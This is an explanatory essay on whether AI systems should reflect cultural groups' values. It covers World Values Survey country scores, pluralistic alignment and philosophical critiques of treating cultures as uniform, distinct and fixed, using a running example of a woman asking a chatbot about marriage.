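# Treating cultures as uniform: a problem for deciding whose values an AI should reflect

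## How cultural groups came to stand for human values in AI

People who build AI systems have to decide whose values a system should reflect, and many decide by cultural group. A cultural group is a set of people whom others class together by nationality, religion, ethnicity, language or a similar marker and assume to share a way of life. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should obey her parents about whom to marry. The chatbot has data on where she lives, and it replies that people in her country think a daughter should follow her parents' wishes. That reply may come from patterns in its training text. To check or correct it, researchers need a record of what people in her country actually think, and they mostly use value surveys.

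### How a country gets a score

In a value survey, researchers ask samples of people, usually country by country, what they approve of or find important. The main one for AI is the World Values Survey, which national teams have run in waves since 1981. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies reports in *World Values Survey (WVS)* that the survey covers over 120 countries with almost 90 per cent of the world's population. An eighth wave began in January 2024. Interviewers put about 250 questions to a representative sample in each country, mostly face to face, according to the page *World Values Survey* by Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies.

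One item in the World Values Survey questionnaire for 2017–2021 is close to the woman's problem. Respondents say whether they strongly agree (coded 1), agree (2), disagree (3) or strongly disagree (4) with the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud". The rows below use raw counts published by the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), which catalogues survey data, in *World Values Survey* (2023) for Egypt, *World Values Survey* (2024) for the United States and another entry for Czechia. The last column is the average of the codes, excluding the few people who gave no answer.

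| Country and year | People interviewed | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2018 | 1,200 | 84.0% | 15.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.16 |
| United States, 2017 | 2,596 | 29.7% | 49.9% | 17.2% | 2.8% | 1.93 |
| Czechia, 2022 | 1,200 | 14.1% | 47.4% | 26.1% | 8.9% | 2.31 |

That average is the simplest form of country score. Published scores usually also weight respondents so that the sample matches the population. The Egyptian average of 1.16 describes nearly everyone in the sample. The Czech average of 2.31 falls between "agree" and "disagree", in a sample where 738 people agreed and 420 did not.

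Researchers can do the same with many questions at once. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built a "cultural map" of the world from ten indicators. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, lists them all. Five form a scale from traditional to secular-rational values: the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of the qualities people want in children. The other five form a scale from survival to self-expression values: happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and a choice between political priorities such as order and free speech.

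*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation. Researchers first put the ten indicators on a common scale. They then run a principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted combinations of answers along which respondents differ most, and keep two combinations. Every respondent now has two scores. A country's position, as *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. One step remains, which is to stretch and shift the result so that it fits the published map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the formula, where PC1 and PC2 are the two components:

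x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

For a sample of 1,200 people this turns 12,000 indicator values into one dot.

The dot would reveal less about the woman's question than the names of the scales suggest. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the scale from survival to self-expression as a measure of how free individuals are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives, which sounds like her situation. Yet none of the five indicators on that scale mentions parents or marriage. Obedience is part of the other scale, through an index of the qualities that people want in children. The item about making one's parents proud is not among the map's ten indicators.

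AI researchers took up the map because they can measure a model against it. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five of OpenAI's language models the ten questions, plotted each model's answers as a point on the map, and measured the straight-line distance from that point to each of 107 countries and territories. This distance is one kind of alignment score, a number for how close a model's survey answers are to those of a person or group. They also tried country prompting, telling a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Their prompt described the model as "an average human being born in" the country and living there.

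The practice continues. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the World Values Survey as widely adopted for testing models. It even uses Slovak respondents in place of those from another Central European country, partly on the grounds that the two countries are next to each other on the cultural map.

### Preference training

Surveys mostly serve to test a model. Much of the way a chatbot answers comes from preference training, in which developers adjust a language model with people's choices between its answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in outline it goes like this:

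1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People, often paid raters, choose the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and to give any new answer a score.
4. They adjust the language model until it tends to write answers that score well.

A newer variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from raters' choices. Sorensen (2025) points out in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that with either method, developers push the model towards averaged preferences without explicitly accounting for how much people differ. Some raters will prefer an answer that tells the woman to decide for herself, and others will prefer one that tells her to listen to her parents. If each answer gets a single score, the scores don't show this disagreement.

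### Why developers turned to pluralism

Early work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, mostly treated human values as a single set. Sorensen grants that this simplification helped research get started but calls it wrong, because values differ between people and within groups, and one person's values change over time. The alternative, called pluralistic alignment, aims to make an AI system serve people with differing values.

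Several reasons for the change are engineering ones, which would matter even to a company with no interest in political philosophy. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging treats human variation as noise when it carries information. They add that a model tuned hard towards one outlook becomes less useful to everyone who does not share it. In *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, Davani and Prabhakaran (2025) of Google trace the problem to the data. Developers commonly ask several people to label a text, for instance as offensive or harmless, and keep only the majority's label. In one sentiment dataset, annotators who identified as Black agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others did. A model trained on majority labels will then work less reliably for the people whom the majority outvoted.

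Sorensen and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that many modern societies regard the acceptance of competing values as a value in itself. This argument is less persuasive for societies that do not prize pluralism, whose values a pluralistic system would also have to respect. The case for pluralism is stronger when it rests on how badly a single average serves actual users.

### The three forms of pluralistic alignment

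"Pluralistic" could mean several things in practice. Sorensen and colleagues gave three definitions, and researchers have used their terms since.

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add further limits, for safety for example. The woman would read the case for deferring to her parents, the case for choosing alone, and the positions in between. If developers count too many answers as reasonable, she gets false balance, with a fringe view presented as equal to a sound one.

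Steerable pluralism means that a user or developer can set the outlook from which the model answers. Given a question and an attribute, the model must give an answer that is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. The attribute may be a single value, a school of philosophy, or a group of people with a shared culture. The woman could ask how a Kantian would see her situation, or what follows if loyalty to family comes first. Sorensen and colleagues warn that overly broad attributes invite stereotypes of the people they are supposed to represent.

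Distributional pluralism requires that, for any question x, a model's probability of giving answer y, P(y | x), equal the share of a reference population that gives that answer. A model that matched the American sample above would strongly agree with the statement about parents in about 30 runs out of 100, agree in 50, disagree in 17 and strongly disagree in 3. This suits a researcher who uses a model to try out a survey. It would be a strange way to advise somebody who asks once, because the advice she got would depend on chance.

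Distributional pluralism always requires choosing a group, because the model has to match a reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask what that population should be for a general system such as ChatGPT, and leave the question open. Steerable pluralism requires the choice only when the model is steered towards a group, rather than towards an attribute such as honesty or a thinker such as Kant. Overton pluralism requires it too, because its definition of "reasonable" appeals to what significant parts of "the population" would accept, and a view with wide support in one country may have hardly any in another.

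Country prompting, as Tao and colleagues used it, steers the model towards a group and then judges the result against the group's average. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions instead, because both groups and models give a spread of answers.

### Three assumptions about groups

Researchers can calculate a country score without believing that the country's people agree. Problems arise when people use the score to represent one person's values, as in the reply to the woman, or as a lasting description of "her culture". They may then make three assumptions, all of which critics dispute. The uniformity assumption is that members of a cultural group hold the same values. The distinctness assumption is that cultural groups have clear boundaries and do not overlap or shape one another. The fixity assumption is that a group's values do not change.

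The assumptions that cultures are distinct, uniform and fixed are easy to confuse, but each can be false while the other two are true. On an isolated island, half the families might let parents choose whom their children marry and half might not, in the same proportion generation after generation. The island's culture would be distinct and its values fixed, but they would not be uniform. On a second isolated island, everyone might believe that parents should choose, until the whole population changes its mind in the same year. That culture would be distinct and uniform, but not fixed. Two neighbouring peoples might intermarry so freely that many people belong to both, and all might have agreed for centuries that parents should choose. Their values would be uniform and fixed, but the two groups would not be distinct.

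Evidence on one assumption therefore settles little about the others. According to the World Values Survey, countries have kept very stable positions relative to each other since the early 1980s, even as growing prosperity and education have moved populations towards secular and self-expression values. This is mixed evidence on whether cultures are fixed, and it provides no evidence that people within any of those countries agree with one another.

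### What people value and what an AI should do

Even a perfect survey would not settle the woman's question. It could show that most people in a country think daughters should obey, but it would not follow that the chatbot should tell her to obey. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that an adviser should defer to the local majority, and a developer who holds that premise has to argue for it. Similarly, the fact that values vary, which Sorensen treats as well established, does not by itself establish his separate claim that AI systems ought to accommodate the variation.

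Davani and Prabhakaran make a similar distinction. They want AI to take account of diverse perspectives, but they see whether it should always adapt to local values as a further, harder question. They suggest that a universal baseline such as human rights may sometimes be desirable. On that view, the woman's freedom to choose a husband might not depend on what her compatriots think.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment in language technology. When annotators labelled each paper by its target behaviour for an AI system, the most frequent label was "underspecified". The papers often didn't clearly define whose values they meant, and they seldom gave a theoretical justification for their design choices. Dönmez and Falenska also separate three things that "values" tends to cover: broad priorities,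 such as loyalty to family; social norms, such as expecting daughters to consult their parents; and moral judgements, such as believing that defying them is wrong. A person can want to make her parents proud, consult them as custom requires, and see nothing wrong in marrying against their advice.

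## Are cultures uniform, separate and unchanging?

The assumptions that cultures are uniform, separate and unchanging tend to go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) reports that some critics say anthropologists have tacitly pictured cultures like the shapes in a Piet Mondrian painting. Mondrian's best-known paintings consist of flat, motionless rectangles, each a single colour and separated from its neighbours by black lines. The critics think an animated Jackson Pollock would come closer. Pollock dripped and flung his paint, so his colours run through one another, and in an animated version they would keep shifting.

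The political philosopher James Tully calls the Mondrian picture the "billiard-ball" concept of culture, and attacks it in *Demands for constitutional recognition*, the opening chapter of his book *Strange Multiplicity* (1995). A billiard ball is the same all the way through and affects other balls only by hitting them. Later in the book, Tully describes citizens as taking part in their state through "criss-crossing and contested narratives" instead of one national story.

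Images like these don't settle much, because a world like a moving Pollock could still contain deep moral disagreement. According to the encyclopedia, dissent within societies may even be a sign of it. The philosophical debate is about a more precise view, cultural essentialism, which holds that certain features define a culture because all its members and only its members share them. Patten (2011) points out in *Rethinking Culture* that this fails if some members lack the feature or some outsiders have it. For example, nearly all the Egyptians in the World Values Survey wanted to make their parents proud, but about four in five Americans did too, so that value can't be what sets Egyptians apart.

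### Who draws the boundaries

Many people get their idea of separate cultures from maps, which show each country in its own colour. It is then easy to assume that each country has its own culture, as when a tourist goes to Thailand to experience "Thai culture". In *Beyond "Culture"*, the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson (1992) list people who don't fit this picture. Some live along a border. Others cross it regularly for work, like farm workers who spend half the year in Mexico and half in the United States. Refugees and emigrants cross permanently, and take their culture with them only in a complicated sense.

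People who stay in one place can also fail to fit a single culture. Gupta and Ferguson quote a young white reggae fan from Balsall Heath, a district of Birmingham in England, who was half Scottish and half Irish and had grown up with black, Pakistani, African and Asian neighbours. "Who do I belong to?" he asked. People use words such as "subculture" to recognise that one place can hold several ways of life, but Gupta and Ferguson think this leaves the basic idea of distinct cultures unchallenged. The two anthropologists also think that communities formed within wider connections from the start, rather than being self-contained until colonialism or capitalism arrived. In their view, colonial rule replaced one set of connections with another.

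The philosopher Uma Narayan also argues against the idea that cultures have sharp boundaries, even ones that don't follow national borders. She does so in a 2000 essay that the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML) reprinted as *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures* (2004). In the "package picture", each culture is a neatly wrapped parcel whose contents differ from those of every other.

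Narayan starts with the boundaries between cultures. Outlooks and ways of life do vary, but the variation would fit many different boundaries. People therefore have to choose where to draw them, and she argues that they do so with political aims in mind.

The names of cultures have histories, and Narayan can date some of them. The ancient Greeks did not think of themselves as Western, although "Western culture" is usually said to begin with them. According to the dictionary Narayan consulted, English speakers began to use "western" for Europe, in contrast to "eastern" or "Oriental", around 1600. People first used "American culture" in contrast to European culture, and only later called both "Western". The label "Indian culture" goes back to the British, who joined an assortment of territories into "British India". Nationalists later used the same label to oppose British rule as Indians.

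Colonisers and colonised both had reasons to exaggerate the contrast between their cultures. The British called Indian culture spiritual to suggest that Indians were not ready to govern themselves. Many Indian nationalists accepted the description but took it to mean that their culture was distinct from the West's and better. Western nations claimed liberty and equality as their own values while they practised slavery, held colonies and denied both values to women at home.

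If people drew the boundaries between cultures, then which culture someone belongs to is not a plain fact either. Narayan asks whether she shares a culture with every other Indian woman and, if so, what they all have in common. She invites readers who consider themselves American or Western to ask the same about the millions of others given that label.

Last, she criticizes the idea that some values or practices are simply central to a culture. In what she calls selective labelling, people with social power decide which changes count as preserving the culture and which count as losing or betraying it. Her example comes from Olayinka Koso-Thomas's work on Sierra Leone, where elaborate initiation rites and a period of training used to precede female circumcision. People gave up nearly all of this because they no longer had the time, money or social arrangements for it. They kept excision, the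 cutting itself, and still regarded it as a crucial part of "preserving tradition". Excision now represents the whole tradition, so a woman who objects to it appears to be attacking the tradition, although people have already abandoned most of it.

Narayan's historical argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. She calls cultural labels "arbitrary", but a recent label with a political origin can still pick out a real difference, and even if several ways of dividing people would fit the facts, that doesn't mean every way would. The point about selective labelling is more damaging, because it holds even if cultures have clear boundaries. It is a reason to distrust any list of a culture's core values until one knows who wrote it. Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot about marriage has relatives who have given up the matchmaker and the week of ceremonies, and who call this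 moving with the times. They may still tell her that she is abandoning her culture if she picks her own husband.

An American feminist who criticises an Indian custom may be accused of imposing Western values. Narayan concludes that the American can reply that some Indian feminists make the same criticism, and that she has more in common with them than with conservatives in her own country. To make this reply, Narayan adds, the American has to know what Indian feminists have written and use her own judgement where they disagree. In an earlier article, *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), Narayan compared essentialism about cultures with essentialism about gender and warned feminists against sharp contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures.

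Benhabib (2018), in *The Claims of Culture*, first published in 2002, objects to political theorists who treat cultures as pieces of a mosaic. Members of a culture disagree about where it ends as well as what it requires, and Benhabib doubts that anyone can identify cultures as discrete wholes. She thinks a culture looks like a whole from outside, while to people inside it is more like a horizon that recedes as they approach. This contrast is a little too simple, since the Indian nationalists in Narayan's history were insiders and described Indian culture as a single whole as readily as the British did.

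Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* that cultures are products of mixture and borrowing, full of contradictions, and that this internal complexity is crucial to their survival. One possible reason is that when a drought, a new trade or a war makes the old way of doing things unworkable, a community where some people already do things differently has an alternative to turn to. If she is right, a summary of a culture that leaves out its dissenters omits people who help it survive.

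### Patten's dilemma

These criticisms create a problem for anyone who thinks that cultures deserve respect. If a culture has no shared core and no clear edge, what is there to respect? Patten, a political theorist, calls this the dilemma of essentialism. He has in mind multiculturalism, the view that states should recognise and accommodate minority cultures, but a developer who wants a chatbot to respect cultures faces it too. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

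1. Anyone who wants to protect or accommodate cultures must be able to tell one culture from another, and to tell a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared.
2. A concept of culture is either essentialist or it isn't.
3. An essentialist concept is false, because beliefs vary within groups and overlap between them. It is also harmful, because efforts to protect a culture's supposed values can oppress the members who don't hold them.
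4. A non-essentialist concept, on which cultures are fluid, mixed and divided, gives no way to tell one culture from another, or change from disappearance.
5. So no concept of culture will do, and the case for accommodating cultures collapses.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step. Patten accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. He complains that other defenders of multiculturalism condemn essentialism but keep talking about cultures without saying what they now mean by the word. He thinks Tully does this after rejecting the billiard-ball view of cultures. Will Kymlicka, a leading theorist of minority rights, distinguishes a culture's changing character from the community that persists through the changes, but he calls identifying such communities a "vexed problem" and insists that they exist.

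### Why shared beliefs and shared meanings fail

Before giving his own answer, Patten considers two familiar definitions of culture. On the first, people share a culture when they hold the same beliefs and values. But in any sizeable group, hardly any important belief is held by every member and by no one outside. The definition also leaves no room for a culture to change, because a culture defined by its beliefs would cease to exist whenever its members changed their minds.

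A looser version might survive, in which members need only hold enough beliefs from a longer list. Patten replies that a high threshold will exclude some members and a low one will include outsiders. An invented example with a list of ten beliefs shows the trade-off. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of holding any one belief and each outsider has a 40 per cent chance, independently of the other beliefs.

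| Beliefs required | Members who qualify | Outsiders who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 of 10 | 65% | 5% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 95% | 37% |

Neither line puts the right people on each side. Patten allows that some combination of list and threshold might occasionally work, but doubts that one would work generally. A long list does better than he suggests. With a hundred such beliefs and a threshold of 55, the test would misplace fewer than one person in 200 in either group. Real beliefs are correlated, though, so a hundred survey answers contain much less information than a hundred independent ones, and a longer list doesn't answer the objection about time. Even where the test works, each member still rejects about 30 of the 100 beliefs, so researchers who sorted people almost perfectly would still be wrong three times in ten if they assumed that a given member held a given belief.

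The second definition replaces private beliefs with public meanings. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that a wink means something because of social convention, whatever the winker believes. A culture might then be a structure of such meanings, which an observer could work out by interpreting what people do.

Patten answers that people disagree about meanings as much as they do about beliefs. When a daughter consults her parents about a suitor, one family may take it as a request for permission and the family next door as a courtesy. If a difference in meaning marks a cultural border, the two families belong to different cultures, and cultures defined this way won't match the groups people have in mind. If one culture can contain both meanings, the definition no longer separates cultures, and the whole world could count as having a single, very fragmented culture.

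Kymlicka replies that people can't exchange meanings, or even argue about them, without a shared background vocabulary. Patten thinks that a conversation needs far less. Strangers from groups that nobody would class together can understand each other with a few clues from the situation. So the fact that people within a group communicate isn't evidence that they share a framework that outsiders lack.

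### A culture as a shared upbringing

Patten builds his own account from a story the ecologist John Terborgh told about Misael, a Machiguenga man from a remote part of the Peruvian Amazon whose skill with bow and arrow is legendary. Misael moves his family to Boca Manu because the school there is better than the one missionaries run in his village. Boca Manu is a river port where people of many origins live and speak Spanish. Nobody there needs an archer, so he takes menial work.

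Terborgh concluded that a culture was being lost, because Misael's children would not hunt as their father did, speak Machiguenga or "think like a Machiguenga". Two critics, Yu and Shepard, objected that he was treating the culture as a fixed thing, almost as a species. The Machiguenga had been changing all along, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Patten accepts the objection but thinks Terborgh was right about the loss, because it depends on who brings up the children. Machiguenga adults did most of this in the village, but in the town the children have teachers from outside the group and will one day have bosses from outside it.

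On this account, a culture continues as long as its existing members control the socialisation of the next generation, meaning the processes that form people's beliefs and values. Socialisation happens in families, schools and workplaces, and through media and language. Members control an institution if they hold most of the key positions in it, or if most of the other people in it already have some upbringing in the group. It does not matter whether anybody chose the change, since the culture may be lost even though Misael chose to move. In French-speaking Quebec, by contrast, the culture continued even though its values and institutions changed dramatically in the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s. French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation that made the changes, and that generation brought up the next.

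A culture can also continue an earlier one without being identical to it, and one culture can branch into several. Patten compares France in 1600 with France and French Canada in 1800. Both later cultures plausibly continued the earlier one. If continuing a culture meant being identical to it, both would have been identical to the culture of 1600 and therefore to each other, which they clearly were not.

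He therefore defines people as sharing a distinct culture to the extent that they have all been subject to one set of formative conditions, while other people have been subject to different ones. He calls this the social lineage account and compares it with the way many biologists define species. These biologists define a species as a population that has bred apart from others, because traits vary too much within species and overlap too much between them to serve as a definition.

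The definition doesn't require members of a culture to agree. Siblings with the same parents turn out differently, and people who attend the same schools may embrace what they learn there, rebel against it, joke about it or ignore it. The schools may also teach conflicting things, because the people who run them disagree. Cultures can also overlap, because each person has other influences, such as religion, travel, reading or a grandmother from elsewhere, and can belong to several cultures at once.

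An obvious objection to Patten is that upbringings are as mixed as beliefs, so they cannot mark out groups either. He answers that members need not have identical influences, only some significant set of institutions in common. People who live in one territory with the same language, legal system and schools will also tend to have the same newspapers and advertisements. Even someone who refuses to watch television deals every day with people who do.

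The opposite worry is that cultures will multiply without limit, since every county and every family forms people in its own way. Patten has three replies. First, families often pass on what the wider society is already discussing, so a million households may all be part of the same process. Second, some institutions treat people differently within a single culture. If the same schools and churches bring up girls for one role and boys for another, the result is one gendered culture rather than two. Third, a formative influence establishes a culture only if it is large enough to matter morally.

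Patten admits that, under this third reply, what counts as a culture depends partly on which questions the inquirer finds important. This brings him close to Narayan, who held that people draw the boundaries between cultures for particular purposes. They still differ on how far the facts limit where the boundaries can be drawn. Patten thinks a historian can investigate whether one group brought up its children apart from another, and that no one can make this true by declaring it for a political project.

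### A migrant's child and a religious minority

Misael's children are a fair test of this account because the map leaves out people like them. Under this account, we don't have to classify them as either "Machiguenga" or "Peruvian". They arrive with what they learned in their village, they still have their parents, and they may stay in touch with relatives. Over the years, the town's school, language and jobs influence them more, and they gradually share less of their culture with the Machiguenga and more with their classmates.

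Patten separates culture from identity, which covers both how people think of themselves and how others classify them. A daughter of Misael might proudly call herself Machiguenga at thirty even though Boca Manu formed her almost entirely. Her brother might reject the name, and his neighbours might use it for him anyway. Patten draws on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argues that ethnic identities in the United States have become more prominent while the separate cultures behind them have faded. Identity can also create culture. Where neighbours discriminate against a group or keep it in its own district, its children grow up under distinct conditions whether they want to or not. A form on which the daughter ticks "Machiguenga" records her identity, but not how much of her upbringing was Machiguenga, let alone whether she thinks parents should choose their daughter's husband.

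National borders regain some importance on this account. The political theorist Anne Phillips finds it odd to assign cousins to different cultures because a border runs between their houses. Patten doesn't find this odd, because the border may determine which schools they attend, which laws they live under and which news they get. He doesn't conclude that everyone in a country shares one culture, since language and other influences vary within it.

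Patten's definition is harder to apply to religious minorities. He mentions religion only briefly, as something that need not follow political boundaries, so the examples here extend his definition to a case he doesn't work out. A small religious community in a large city would easily meet the definition if it had its own schools, shops and newspaper and its members mostly married one another. A congregation of the same faith across town might send its children to state schools and meet once a week for worship. Religion forms its members too, but perhaps not enough for them to count as a separate culture. The two groups could therefore share a creed but differ in whether they have a culture of their own.

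Patten's definition separates a religious community's culture from its faith, although religion seems to suit essentialism because a faith can state what its members must believe. A man who grows up in the community and stops believing at twenty has left the faith but keeps the formation. He still knows the songs, the arguments and what his relatives will say. A woman who converts at forty holds every required belief but has had almost none of the upbringing. A survey that groups people by religion may class the convert with the community and leave out the man who grew up there, or do the reverse, depending on how it words the question.

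The same example exposes a gap in Patten's test for continuity, which does not measure how members divide control among themselves. If six elderly men run the community's schools, the test still counts the schools as controlled by members. As long as the six keep their positions, transmission continues without disruption, and they can decide what the children learn to call tradition. This is Narayan's selective labelling, backed by an institution. The test isn't meant to show that a culture is good, and Patten grants that some cultures may be so oppressive that they have no value at all.

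### What a person's culture is evidence of

Governments have to act on some view of whether cultures are uniform, separate and unchanging. *Can Hybrid Cultures Be Normative?* (Gerber, 2016) opens with a case from the Swiss Alps. The operator of Bar Amici wanted to put up a neon sign with the bar's Italian name. Local rules required signs in Romansh, a language that most people in the valley speak but fewer than one in a hundred Swiss people do. The local authority refused permission, and in 1990 Switzerland's highest court upheld the refusal, ruling that preserving the "homogeneity of existing language regions" was a public interest that could justify limits on the freedom of commerce.

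Yet Gerber describes Romansh culture as highly fragmented and internally contested. He agrees with the critics that cultures are indeterminate but denies that they lose their value as a result. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, he argues that a culture is a growing store of habits for solving problems, which people acquire by settling one conflict after another. Division is therefore part of what makes a culture valuable. This explains why someone might regret the decline of Romansh without believing that its speakers agree. Patten's criterion is more definite than Gerber's account about who belongs to the culture. On either view, the court could have protected a Romansh upbringing, for instance through schools and broadcasting, without assuming that everyone in the valley was alike.

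Patten's account can identify a cultural group by who brought up whom, without any facts about what its members now believe. Quebecers before and after the Quiet Revolution, for example, belong to one continuous culture but have very different values. Inferring a particular person's values from their culture therefore requires a premise that Patten's account does not supply.

Belonging to a culture may still be some evidence of what a person values. Patten argues that Misael can reasonably expect to find the rituals he cares about more reliably among Machiguengas than in the dominant culture, because upbringing affects how often people affirm a given preference. Surveys are needed to measure how much a person's culture changes the odds that she holds a value, and the answer may differ from one value to the next.

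Patten expects people who grow up under the same institutions to acquire a common stock of stories, references and "points of concern", which speakers assume that everyone knows, even if they disagree with one another. The woman who asked about marriage has probably heard the case for obeying her parents many times, and knows what her relatives would say if she refused. A chatbot with information about where she grew up has some reason to assume this, but far less reason to assume that the case persuaded her, and her question suggests that she has doubts.

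## How the assumptions distort moral judgement

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman what people in her country think about marriage. It then adds that obeying her parents is right in her culture, though it might be wrong in another, and that outsiders have no business criticising the custom. Many people would find this reply respectful.

In an ancient story about moral differences between cultures, everyone from the same culture gives the same answer. The Greek historian Herodotus told it about the Persian king Darius. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Darius asked some Greeks what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said nothing would. He then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as Greeks did, and the idea horrified them.

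### The argument from cultural difference

The argument that people build on such stories has four steps:

1. Societies disagree about a practice, such as letting parents choose whom their daughters marry.
2. Nobody can resolve the disagreement by reasoning and evidence.
3. So the practice is right for them and wrong for us.
4. So outsiders should not judge it.

The argument starts from a case of what philosophers call descriptive moral relativism, the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality and that this disagreement outweighs their agreement. It concludes with a rule about how to behave and a case of metaethical moral relativism, the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of a group.

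Societies may disagree about morality only because their circumstances or factual beliefs differ. Some nomadic peoples accepted infanticide because they could not feed another child, and people elsewhere might have done the same in their place. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even under the best conditions for inquiry that humans could hope for. It is hard to show that any actual disagreement is radical in this sense. One widely discussed candidate comes from work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They pointed to a "culture of honor" in the South that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers there came from herding regions, where a reputation for revenge kept thieves away from a man's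 cattle. Some philosophers tentatively argue that this moral difference would persist even if everyone had full information. If they are right, one of the best candidates for a radical disagreement is within a single country.

Even if a moral disagreement cannot be resolved, it does not necessarily follow that each side is right by its own standards. There might be a moral truth that nobody can know, or no moral truth at all.

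The inference from relativism to not judging other societies is even weaker. Most relativists think that people do and should judge by their own standards, so a relativist can condemn a foreign custom as freely as anyone else. And if "do not judge other societies" applies to everyone, it is a universal moral rule, which relativists say doesn't exist. To support the inference, David Wong, an American philosopher who defends relativism, adds the premise that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, supposing the others were rational and well informed. If another society's basic standards really differ, there may be no such justification. But Wong took the premise from Kant, who was not a relativist, and the argument works only for people who accept that premise.

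### Where the three assumptions come in

The argument depends on who "they" and "we" are. A society can take a side in a disagreement only if its members hold one view, so the argument assumes uniformity from the start. Without that assumption, the opening claim becomes that most people there accept the practice and most people here reject it. That may be true and worth knowing, but it is no longer clear what "right for them" means for the people there who reject the practice.

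The distinctness assumption supports the claim that nobody can resolve the disagreement between two societies. Relativists can grant that people who share a moral framework sometimes settle disputes by reasoning, but they argue that two societies often don't share one. If members of both societies practise the same religion, read the same books or marry each other, they probably share some standards to argue from, though whether they can settle a dispute depends on the dispute. Some people will also belong to both societies, and for them the disputed practice would have to be both right and wrong.

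Without the fixity assumption, "right for them" has to mean right for them at a particular time. Slavery was permissible by the standards Americans accepted before the Civil War, but not by those they accepted afterwards. A relativist can say that it was right for Americans in one decade and wrong for them in the next, but has no settled standard to apply to the years between, when people most wanted an answer.

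In 1947 the American Anthropological Association made a version of the argument to the United Nations, which was preparing a declaration of human rights. The association wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Many of its members disagreed with the statement issued in their name.

### Disagreement inside a society

None of this refutes descriptive relativism. If cultures contain dissenters and influence one another, it is harder to find out what a society's values are and whether societies disagree, but they may still disagree. Wong's own definition, in his 1998 entry on relativism for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, covers diversity between individuals as well as between societies, so every dissenter is further evidence for descriptive relativism as he defines it.

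Variety within countries can move some moral disagreement inside them without reducing the total. In an invented example, two countries have equal populations. Everyone in the first thinks parents should choose their daughters' husbands, and everyone in the second thinks they shouldn't. People from different countries always disagree, and compatriots never do. If support for parental choice is instead 80 per cent in the first country and 20 per cent in the second, people from different countries disagree 68 per cent of the time and compatriots 32 per cent. In both cases, two people picked at random from the whole population disagree half the time.

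Comparing majorities can also hide disagreement. If 80% of people in each country side with the parents, the majorities agree, but nearly a third of all pairs of people disagree.

Variety within cultures is a problem for metaethical relativism. A relativist can explain a dispute between two uniform countries by saying that each has its own standard, but this explanation will not work for a dispute between two sisters who grew up in the same house.

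### Whose standards count

Anyone who makes moral truth depend on a group has to say which group. The woman who asked about marriage has a nationality, a religion, an ethnic group, a home town and a generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing objective shows which of these groups has moral authority over her, and that choosing one is already a moral decision. Her uncle may choose "our people" and she may choose "women of my age in this city". Agreeing on the group would more or less settle their argument about the marriage.

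Gilbert Harman, another American relativist, identifies the relevant group without dividing people into cultures. He argues that when we say somebody ought to do something, we imply that she has a reason that motivates her to do it. People usually have such reasons because they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave, so the relevant group is whoever takes part in the agreement. But on this view, if the woman never accepted the agreement about daughters, her relatives cannot use it to tell her what she ought to do. Nor can anyone tell a tyrant who has accepted no agreement with his victims that he ought to stop, at least in Harman's sense of "ought".

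J. David Velleman thinks that people have to make sense to one another to live together, and that each community therefore develops its own repertoire of intelligible actions. Asking a father for permission to marry might be a recognised act in one place and have no counterpart in another. Because people's reasons for acting come from this shared repertoire, he concludes that morality is valid only locally. It follows that people in different communities cannot straightforwardly disagree, because they are not talking about the same actions. Velleman accepts this and speaks of diversity instead. But if he is right, the argument from cultural difference can no longer start from the claim that societies disagree. It is also hard to say that a feminist in India and one in America object to the same custom, as Narayan thinks they often do.

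A relativist can also stop tying moral standards to actual communities. A moral claim is then true relative to a standpoint, such as one that puts family loyalty first, and anyone anywhere can hold that standpoint. Criticisms of the assumption that cultures are uniform and distinct barely weaken this version of relativism. However, the chatbot can no longer infer the woman's standpoint from her nationality.

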